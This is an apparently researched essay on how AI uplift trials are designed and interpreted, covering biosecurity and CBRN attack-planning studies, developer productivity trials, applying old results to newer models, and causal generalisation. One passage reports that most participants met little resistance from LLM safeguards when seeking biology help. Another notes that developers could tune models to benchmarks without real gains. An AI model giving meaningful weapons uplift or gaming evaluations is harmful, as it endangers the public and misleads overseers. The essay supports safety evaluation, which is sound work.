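In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, LLMs made no clear difference on one set of tasks. Participants averaged 0.53 with LLMs and 0.58 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for these tasks, and they suspect that this removed much of the LLMs' advantage, which was finding the right literature.

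### What "LLMs do not help" gets wrong

Four people in the LLM group finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is too wide to support the claim that LLMs have no effect. If 6.6% of novices finish without LLMs, the interval is compatible with anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% finishing with them. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 12%.

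After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that combined results from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate by 1.42 on a "typical" task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). Because they chose this analysis after seeing those rates, it is weaker evidence than the planned test, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large benefit is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

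LLMs may have helped most with growing cells, which 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group managed. This difference just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% versus 62.5%), but the group people were randomly assigned to could have affected their attendance, so this comparison is less reliable.

The trial also can't show that LLMs help everyone equally. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of LLMs on people's success at growing cells depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with LLMs, and found no clear differences. But a trial of 153 people would detect only very large differences.

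### What "LLMs enable attacks" gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on seven of eight sets of tasks, and novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. This is good evidence that LLMs can make up for some missing knowledge. But accuracy with LLMs was only about 17% overall, and participants did not have to make anything.

The comparison with experts is also uneven. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices usually had up to an hour and a half. Some of the novices' advantage could come from the extra time.

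Only ten people, with degrees in subjects such as film, sociology and English literature, provided the answers for six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without LLMs rather than being randomly assigned to a condition. Together they answered about 200 questions, so the study sampled questions much better than it sampled people. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, worked on the coding and longer tasks.

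Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people normally get from experience, and a computer test can't measure most of it. Scale AI goes further in its announcement, saying that a few hours with an LLM can in some cases approximate years of studying biology. But biology students also learn to work in a laboratory and to notice when an answer is wrong, and the study didn't test whether novices had acquired either skill.

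### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would cover only one part of the risk. For each group of potential attackers,

expected harm = people with intent × share who try × chance of success × damage if they succeed

The total risk is the sum of the risks from all groups. An uplift trial usually estimates how AI changes one group's chance of success, often at only one stage of an attack. It can't show how many people want to cause harm. It also can't show whether AI would persuade more of them to try, because everyone in the trial has agreed to attempt the task.

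The average uplift among novices can therefore be a poor guide to risk. In the table, a thousand determined novices and ten skilled people attempt an attack each year. Model A triples each novice's chance of success, and model B doubles each skilled person's.

| Invented example | Each novice's chance | Each skilled person's chance | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
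| Model A | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 |
| Model B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.021 |

A trial with novices would find a threefold uplift from model A and none from model B, but B adds five times as much risk as A (0.010 extra attacks a year, compared with 0.002). If each attack by a skilled attacker did ten times as much damage as one by a novice, B would add fifty times as much expected harm. Recruiting both groups in proportion to their numbers wouldn't help much, because B raises a person's chance by an average of only 1% of its starting value.

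The ranking depends on how many people are in each group. With more than 5,000 determined novices, model A would add more attacks than model B. Nobody knows the real numbers, and an uplift trial doesn't help find them.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, used expert judgement to fill this gap. They surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. When the forecasters imagined that a repeat of the Active Site trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

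A fivefold increase in novices' success thus slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. A proportional increase would have brought it to 1.5%. The risk probably rose less than that partly because the forecasts covered accidents as well as attacks, and laboratory accidents mostly involve trained people. The forecasters may also have expected other obstacles to stop many novices who could do the laboratory work.

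These figures are opinions, and the same people had predicted the trial itself poorly. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering it was reasonable because laboratory work proved harder for novices than expected, but the two February 2026 studies don't determine how large the change should be.

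### Novices or experts

If harm depends mainly on a few skilled actors, as in model B, researchers should test experts. Experts know what to ask an LLM and can often tell when its answer is wrong, so they may benefit from a new LLM long before novices do. Waiting for a trial to find novice uplift could therefore mean acting too late. Past cases give this concern some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to develop biological weapons, had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

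The case for studying novices is that there are so many more of them than experts. If only one person in a million would ever attempt mass murder, a country's few hundred thousand biologists may include nobody who would, while its general population includes hundreds. Experts may also gain less from AI, because they can already do much of what it would help with. But a smaller percentage gain can still matter more, just as the doubling mattered more than the tripling in the invented example.

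Studies can also test people who are neither complete novices nor experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. A trial could compare several levels of training, but it would need a large sample to measure the differences between them.

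METR expects studies of expert teams working on new weapon designs to be substantially harder to run than the Active Site trial. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and dangerous research needs stricter oversight. Experts also vary widely in skill, so two small groups could easily differ by chance.

A **crossover design** reduces the last problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it. Researchers randomize the order and compare each expert's two results. This removes the effect of lasting differences in skill, but the two tasks must be about equally hard, and anything people learn from the AI in the first task could carry over to the second. For long projects, finding a second task that is equally hard but different enough may be nearly impossible.

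Testing both novices and experts would be sensible, because novice trials provide evidence about how many more people could become dangerous, while expert trials could give an earlier warning. A null result for either group shouldn't reassure anyone about the other.

### Stand-ins for attackers and attacks

The volunteers in uplift trials differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, half of them studying biological sciences, so they may have been better prepared than many would-be attackers. But they were paid by the hour and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might continue for years.

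The trial also barred both groups from posting questions on forums, sending messages or studying the tasks at home. These rules help to isolate the effect of the LLMs, but a real attacker could ask an unsuspecting expert for help. If both groups could do that, LLMs might add less, or they might add more by helping people work out whom to ask and what to say.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) says that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit. It recommends recording participants' backgrounds and designing the trial around an explicit **threat model**, a description of the attacker's motives, skills and resources. A trial about a lone amateur, for example, shouldn't supply expensive equipment that the amateur couldn't get.

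The task is also a stand-in. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and it didn't ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. The result therefore doesn't cover getting the equipment or materials, let alone using a weapon. It also covers only one route to harm.

A trial published in July 2026 shows how much the choice of route can matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model. They had 527 non-experts write plans for an imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

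The model met the researchers' criteria for providing "material uplift" only in the radiological domain, which concerns weapons that spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. A study of biology alone would have missed this, and averaging over the four domains would have hidden it.

The biology result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. It comes from comparing 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who worked without it. Even before the correction for testing many outcomes, a comparison of that size would have only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, so the model could have improved biology plans somewhat without the study detecting it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists also had to guess whether they would work.

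The AI system tested in a trial can differ from the one available to the public. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers, which was reasonable because they wanted to know what the models could contribute. If classifiers only remove help, the public versions of those models would give the same novices no more uplift than the trial's versions did. But if the trial had found a large uplift, it would have shown what the safeguards had to prevent, not that the public products were equally helpful to attackers.

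Gupta and colleagues found that the original model helped people write better radiological plans. In response, Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters, and the researchers report that the changed model no longer exceeded their thresholds. "This model increases radiological risk" would therefore be a misleading description of the released product.

The LLM safeguards in the Scale AI and SecureBio study seem to have been weak. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an LLM's classification of participants' written comments, so it includes people who didn't mention the safeguards at all. The classification may also be unreliable, since the classifier identified LLM refusals in the comments of 22% of participants who worked without an LLM.

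### Description instead of hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues question whether uplift studies should test for statistical significance. Their pilot study involved ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had no experience of laboratory biology. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Both groups attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

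On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without completed all three days. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four people with ChatGPT and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

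Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the main aim should be detailed observation rather than a formal test, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would record what people do, where they make mistakes and how the AI affects this. They also recommend splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so researchers can see where each person gets stuck.

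In preparatory work with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the researchers observed that the AI often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A count of successes would not have revealed this. The observation also suggests that a developer could, as a safeguard, have its model refuse to give instructions for operating certain laboratory equipment.

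The Active Site trial also supports describing results in detail. Its main result couldn't explain why so few people finished, but the notebooks showed that many had followed a plan that couldn't work. This kind of explanation is more useful than a success rate for predicting the effect of a better model.

But describing how people use AI can't replace comparing people who have it with people who don't. A novice who succeeds with an LLM might also have succeeded without it, and researchers who look through long transcripts can usually find a plausible story for any result. Because people vary, studies should recruit more of them and assign them at random rather than give up on estimating an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better, and they suggest giving AI to at least 100 people if the aim is to see a success that happens about 1% of the time. With 100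 people, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

They also argue that uplift studies don't currently have to support a single yes-or-no decision. This is less convincing when a developer has to decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release. That decision requires an estimate of how much the AI helps and how large the error could be, though not a significance test. The best design would probably combine a randomized comparison chosen in advance with detailed records of each step.

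### How developers word their thresholds

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to thresholds of dangerous capability. According to Gupta and colleagues, these frameworks largely require three things of an uplift study:

- The users must be non-experts.
- The model's help must enable them to produce and use a weapon reliably.
- The model must give expert-level instruction, and the resulting uplift must be "material", meaning statistically significant and large enough to matter.

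Under these frameworks, developers turn such requirements into tests in substantially different ways. Gupta and colleagues applied several criteria to the same model and showed how much these differences can matter.

| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of assisted plans rated as having expert-level instruction | Met (69%) | Met (19%) | Met (68%) | Met (26%) |
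| Material uplift over public tools | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Estimated chance of success above a threshold based on past attacks | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met |

A developer whose threshold was "the model gives expert-level instruction" would have to respond in all four domains. If the threshold was "the model materially improves on public tools", only the radiological result would require a response. Only the second threshold measures uplift. The first describes what the model can do and has no control condition, so a model could meet it by repeating a good textbook.

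"Material" also needs a numerical threshold. Gupta and colleagues required an improvement of at least 10% of the scale, which is ten percentage points when specialists estimate a plan's chance of success. An increase from 50% to 60% would meet this threshold, but an increase from 1% to 9% would not, even though it makes success nine times as likely. For a rare catastrophe, a developer might reasonably care more about the second increase.

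They also required the improvement to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they had written the day before. Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely but a missed danger more likely. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement measured in the revision test could come from having a second day to work on the plan.

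"Non-expert" can also mean different people. For the biological domain, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. Some of the film and literature graduates in the Scale AI and SecureBio study might have had too little training to qualify. If a framework's thresholds cover only non-experts, a model that helps skilled attackers could pass every test, as model B would in the invented example.

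A threshold that requires statistically significant uplift also favors developers who run small trials, because a trial with fewer people is less likely to detect a real danger and the model is more likely to pass. A safer rule would require the developer to show that the uplift is below a stated limit. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, the models in the Active Site trial would pass the rule based on significance but fail the safer one, because the interval extends to 2.62 times the success rate without the models.

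## Applying a result to newer models and more practised users

AI companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR. Anyone who cites the trial today is applying a result about older models, and people used to those models, to newer models and their users. Using a result from one population, system or time to estimate an effect in another is called **transport**. It works only if the differences between the two cases don't change the effect, or if researchers can correct for them.

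### When reweighting is enough

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine researchers who run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group from the trial and weight it by New York's age distribution:

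P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here do(x) means giving everyone treatment *x*, *y* is the outcome, *z* is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The invented school districts needed the same kind of reweighting.

Reweighting can go wrong if the researchers measure the wrong trait. Suppose they recorded language skills, which don't affect the outcome but are correlated with age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result already applies to New York, and reweighting by skills would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result does need correcting. The data on skills could look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

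Someone who had spent 50 hours with chatbots by early 2023 was probably an enthusiast, while someone with 50 hours at the end of 2026 may be a reluctant late starter. The two could benefit differently from the same model, so reweighting an old trial by hours of chatbot use could give misleading results.

Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in a **selection diagram**, a causal graph with extra square nodes. Each square points to something that may work differently in the two populations. Researchers who want to apply a chatbot trial to a second university might draw this one:

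■ → prior knowledge → exam score ← chatbot access

The square means that students at the two universities may differ in how much they already know. No square points to the exam score, so the researchers are making the strong assumption that prior knowledge and chatbot access affect scores in the same way at both universities. If that is right, reweighting by prior knowledge is enough. If the second university has a newer chatbot, the researchers should add a square pointing to the exam score. They will then need evidence from that university or a further assumption about how the chatbots compare.

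Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list "threats" to a result rather than the assumptions that would justify applying it elsewhere, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. A diagram is useful because it invites that criticism. A critic can point to a difference between the two settings that should have been marked with a square.

Reweighting can't help when the target includes a kind of system or use that the study didn't include. Suppose a trial found a gain of 0.10 SD among programmers who asked a chatbot questions, but 40% of the programmers at a company now hand whole tasks to agents. The average effect at the company is 0.60 × 0.10 plus 0.40 × the effect of agents, which the trial didn't measure. If that effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5 SD, the average could be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.26 SD.

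### A slowdown in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial whose result is easy to apply too widely. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

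Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, and the projects' size and age, contributed to the slowdown. They warned against overgeneralizing and said the results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

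The psychologist Lee Cronbach's list of units (usually people), treatments, outcomes and settings is a quick way to check for such differences. The last column describes an invented company deciding whether to buy coding agents.

| | Early-2025 trial | Company at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Experts on their own projects | New staff as well as experts |
| Treatments | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Current agents, often several at once |
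| Outcomes | Time to complete a task | Working software released each month |
| Settings | Open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code | Commercial projects, some of them new |

The company differs from the trial in every row, so it can learn very little from the 19% figure. Later methodologists added mechanisms and time to the list, and time is especially important for AI.

### Three ways a result goes out of date

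A result about AI can go out of date because the model improves, users learn to use it, or the control condition comes to include AI. These changes can cancel out. Each row in this invented example adds one change to the row above.

| | Score with AI | Control group's score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| The model improves | 66 | 50 | +16 |
| Users learn to use it | 72 | 50 | +22 |
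| The control group's software gains AI features | 72 | 62 | +10 |

Someone who repeated the trial would find the same effect of +10 and might conclude that nothing had changed, even though both groups now score 12 points higher. If the test measured a dangerous skill, that 12-point rise would matter more than the unchanged effect.

A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) isolates the effect of using a newer model. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the models were assigned at random, users' growing experience can't explain the gap, but the pilot used only one task.

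Users' learning is harder to study because it can take months. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little uplift from AI but succeed at the same task after six months of learning about it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though METR suggests that doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

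Another expert wished that studies would separate how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use it a few years after launch. A school choosing software for next term mainly needs to know about current use, but a company deciding whether to let anyone download a model needs to know about later use, because it can't take the model back.

To better estimate the effect a model will have later, researchers can recruit heavy users or give participants weeks of training. They should also record each person's skill with AI before the trial to see whether the effect grows with skill. But even the best users in a trial know only the techniques discovered so far, and other companies may take months to build tools that make the model more useful.

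Even in early 2025, the control condition included some AI. Becker and colleagues let developers use search engines on the tasks where AI was not allowed, and some search engines use AI themselves. Within a year, METR had the bigger problem of finding developers who would work without AI at all.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

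| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up by itself. The change from +19% to −18% is a little more than twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it probably isn't all due to chance. But six of the original developers didn't return, and those who did had newer tools, more practice and different tasks. We can't tell from the trials how much each of these differences contributed.

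METR calls the new data an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR thinks the lower rate also put people off, since the first trial had paid $150. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

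The people still willing to work without AI were therefore probably those who expected to gain least from it, and the tasks they submitted were probably ones where it helped least. METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true benefit. Suppose new developers held back 40% of their tasks, that AI would have halved the time for those, and that all tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving would be 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 50%, or about 22%, instead of the estimated 4%. Researchers couldn't recover that figure by reweighting the submitted tasks, because the trial has no data on the kind of task developers held back.

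Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

### What holds now

"AI slows experienced developers down" fairly described METR's first trial, but it isn't a reasonable claim about the tools of late 2026. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The size of the benefit is much less certain, partly because the available estimates measure different outcomes.

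METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People can use AI to finish many low-value tasks quickly. Even the lower figures may be too high, because participants in the first developer trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

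Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't speed up the other half, a standard economic model implies that their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI-written code also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the factor falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

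METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast Anthropic's models are improving, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate of about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. That estimate is of the effect on a whole company's progress, so it can't replace the missing estimate for an individual developer.

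### Remedies

Researchers who keep the frozen model version from a study can later randomly assign current users to that model or a newer one, as METR did with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. This separates the model's improvement from the users' learning. Recruitment should also be easier, because nobody has to work without AI. But the trial measures only the benefit of upgrading, so a company that wants to know the benefit of AI compared with none still needs people who will work without it.

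METR's other ideas for developer trials include paying participants more, running shorter and more intensive experiments, and giving everyone the same task. With a fixed task, people can't hold back work they would rather do with AI, but they can still refuse to take part.

For biosecurity, METR proposes a series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs of such a trial are fixed, so adding another model is relatively easy. The proposal depends on the developer being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

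Small trials are more useful as a series than one at a time. With 100 people in each, two successive trials would have to differ by about 0.55 SD for the change to be statistically significant. Eight trials at six-month intervals would have an 80% chance of detecting a steady change of about 0.17 SD a year. This only works if tasks, recruitment and the control condition stay the same, and the control condition is the hardest to keep constant.

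Between human trials, researchers could use benchmark scores to predict a new model's effect on people. They would run trials with several models, then estimate how the effect rises with a model's score. They need this estimate because a high score alone can mislead. For example, o3's virology score would have misled anyone who used it to predict the Active Site result.

A benchmark used in this way is like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if cholesterol is found to predict heart disease, drug makers will rush to lower cholesterol directly, and researchers will then have to reassess their predictions for the changed population. Developers could similarly train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it more helpful to people. The link between benchmark scores and helpfulness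 can also change as users learn, and a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. In METR's update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. At best, benchmarks can extend a trial's result to somewhat better models for a while.

A claim about a mechanism may last longer than one about a product. In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, Slough and Tyson (2024) treat causal mechanisms as central to explaining what carries over between contexts, places and times. One claim about a mechanism is that people who delegate a task get less practice at it, and so learn less. A selection diagram for two chatbots would have a square pointing to how much users delegate, because that depends on the product, but none pointing to how practice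 builds skill. A school could then assess a new chatbot by finding out how much work students delegate to it.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. People with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial and Turkish students with GPT Base seem to have practised less and later did worse alone, but neither team assigned the amount of practice at random. Researchers could test the mechanism by having everyone delegate the same task, then giving a random half the practice they had missed. If delegation harms learning by reducing practice, that half should do better than the other half when tested alone.

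Even a well-supported mechanism rarely predicts the size of an effect, and another mechanism can outweigh it. For example, the patent lawyers kept an advantage after they stopped using their AI tool. If using the tool had cut into their drafting practice, they presumably learned enough from it to more than make up for the loss.

Mechanisms can also stop applying. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output didn't rise in proportion. With agents, this was because colleagues had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The claim that faster coding raises output only as far as reviewers can keep up could remain true through many generations of coding agents,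 but it would no longer apply to a company whose AI could reliably do the reviewing too.

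## Deciding how general a claim should be

Chen and Stratton's study could support a narrow claim about coding agents at the companies they examined, or the broader one about reviewers' capacity. An even broader claim would be that AI raises output. A narrower claim is easier to defend but less useful to people whose situation differs. Philosophers, statisticians and decision theorists have all worked on how general a claim should be.

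### Causes that fit their effects

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that pecks at red targets and no others. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The scarlet colour caused the peck" is too narrow, because she would also have pecked at crimson. "The target having a colour caused the peck" is too broad, because she ignores blue and green. "The red colour caused the peck" is just specific enough, and Yablo calls such a cause **proportional** to its effect.

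In *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher James Woodward treats claims that are too general differently from claims that are too specific. Suppose Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Saying she pecked because the target was coloured falsely implies that she would peck at a blue one, while saying she pecked because it was scarlet only omits that she would peck at other shades of red. Yablo thought the scarlet claim was false as well. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with the example of a formula that gives 6 for an input of 3 and also for an input of 22. "The input of 3 produced the 6" is surely true, even though 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree, so a narrow claim can be true and still leave out information that people want.

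"Chatbots harm learning" is too general, like "coloured", because it implies that GPT Tutor would have lowered the Turkish students' exam scores much as GPT Base did. "GPT Base harms learning" is too specific, like "scarlet", if other chatbots that give students the answers have the same effect. Yablo could stipulate which colours make Sophie peck, but researchers have tested only a few chatbots. They still need experiments to find the pattern before proportionality can help them describe it.

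**Stability** is a separate standard. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, defines it as whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, say that proportionality concerns how finely to describe the cause, while stability concerns which other conditions to mention. For the Turkish trial, proportionality helps decide between "GPT Base" and "chatbots that give answers". Stability helps decide whether to add "with a teacher in the room", which depends on whether the loss would be similar without one.

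According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward also recommends choosing categories that separate causes that work through distinct pathways and that people can change independently. "AI use" fails this test because it combines copying answers with checking finished work, and a teacher can discourage copying while encouraging checking. Total cholesterol fails for a similar reason, and *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* calls it unsuitable as a cause.

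### Why not list every cause?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't pick out the right level. Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality required each state of the cause to match a different state of the effect. "Red rather than not red" meets this requirement, but so does "scarlet rather than cyan", since Sophie the pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. So the definition gives no reason to prefer "red".

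Franklin-Hall argues that one obvious repair, requiring the cause to cover every way of getting the effect, goes much too far. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with electricity. Under that requirement, the best explanation of the peck would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", which is nearly empty and unlike anything scientists say.

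In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) answers that the purpose of a causal explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. "Red rather than not red" gives all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. The long list adds information too, but loses some. From "red", we learn that changing the colour alone would have prevented this peck, whereas from the list we learn only that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if someone had ruled out all four causes.

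A school whose exam scores have fallen might conclude that a noisy room, a missing textbook or a chatbot that gave students answers lowered them. This claim covers more possibilities than one about the chatbot alone, but the school couldn't tell from it whether replacing the chatbot would be enough to raise scores again.

Blanchard's reply is meant to cover only single events, and it is convincing for those. Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes would be a perfectly good answer to why pigeons peck in general. Most claims about AI risk are also general, so a list can be a good answer there too, as long as its items stay separate.

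It is harder to tell whether a general term names a real category or just a list of different things. "Chatbots that give answers" covers many products, just as "red" covers many shades. One solution in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* is to group causes that produce their effect by similar processes. If answer-giving chatbots all reduce learning by reducing practice, they belong together. If one reduces practice and another teaches incorrect mathematics, a single claim about both would be less useful, because a more accurate model would fix only the second problem.

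### When narrow categories have little data

Even a well-chosen category may have too little data. A single estimate for all chatbots hides the differences between them, but an estimate for each chatbot may be based on so few students that it mostly reflects chance. Gelman and Hill's *Multilevel Linear Models* describes a compromise between ignoring the groups ("complete pooling") and estimating each one alone ("no pooling"). With **partial pooling**, researchers move each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and move it further when the group has less data.

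The University of Toronto's course notes illustrate this with measurements from different counties. An analyst should rely heavily on a county's own data if it has 30 measurements, mostly on the overall mean if it has two, and entirely on the overall mean if it has none.

In a chatbot trial, the calculation is

partially pooled effect = w × trial's estimate + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

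Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across chatbots and SE is the trial's standard error. With *n* students split equally between two groups, SE² is 4σ²/n, as before. The weight *w* on the trial's own result therefore rises with both the sample size and the variation across chatbots.

Suppose chatbots raise scores by 0.10 SD on average, with a τ of 0.20 and a σ of 1. Three chatbots each lowered scores by 0.20 SD in trials, and nobody has tested a fourth.

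| Students in the trial (invented) | Trial's estimate | Weight on it | Partially pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | −0.20 | 94% | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.09 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 50% | −0.05 | −0.33 to 0.23 |
| 25 | −0.20 | 20% | +0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| None | – | 0% | +0.10 | −0.29 to 0.49 |

All three trials found the same loss, but only the largest is good evidence that its chatbot does harm. For the chatbot tested with 25 students, the best estimate is a small gain. The intervals treat the overall mean and τ as known, so they are too narrow. According to Breheny's lecture notes, the weight on the overall mean is also the share of the original variance that remains after the trial. The trial with 100 students therefore removes half of that variance, and the one with 25 removes a fifth.

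If chatbots differed much less (τ = 0.05), even the trial with 1,600 students would get only half the weight, and its estimate would become −0.05. The estimate from 100 students would become +0.08, close to the overall mean. A broad claim would then be almost as good as separate claims about each product.

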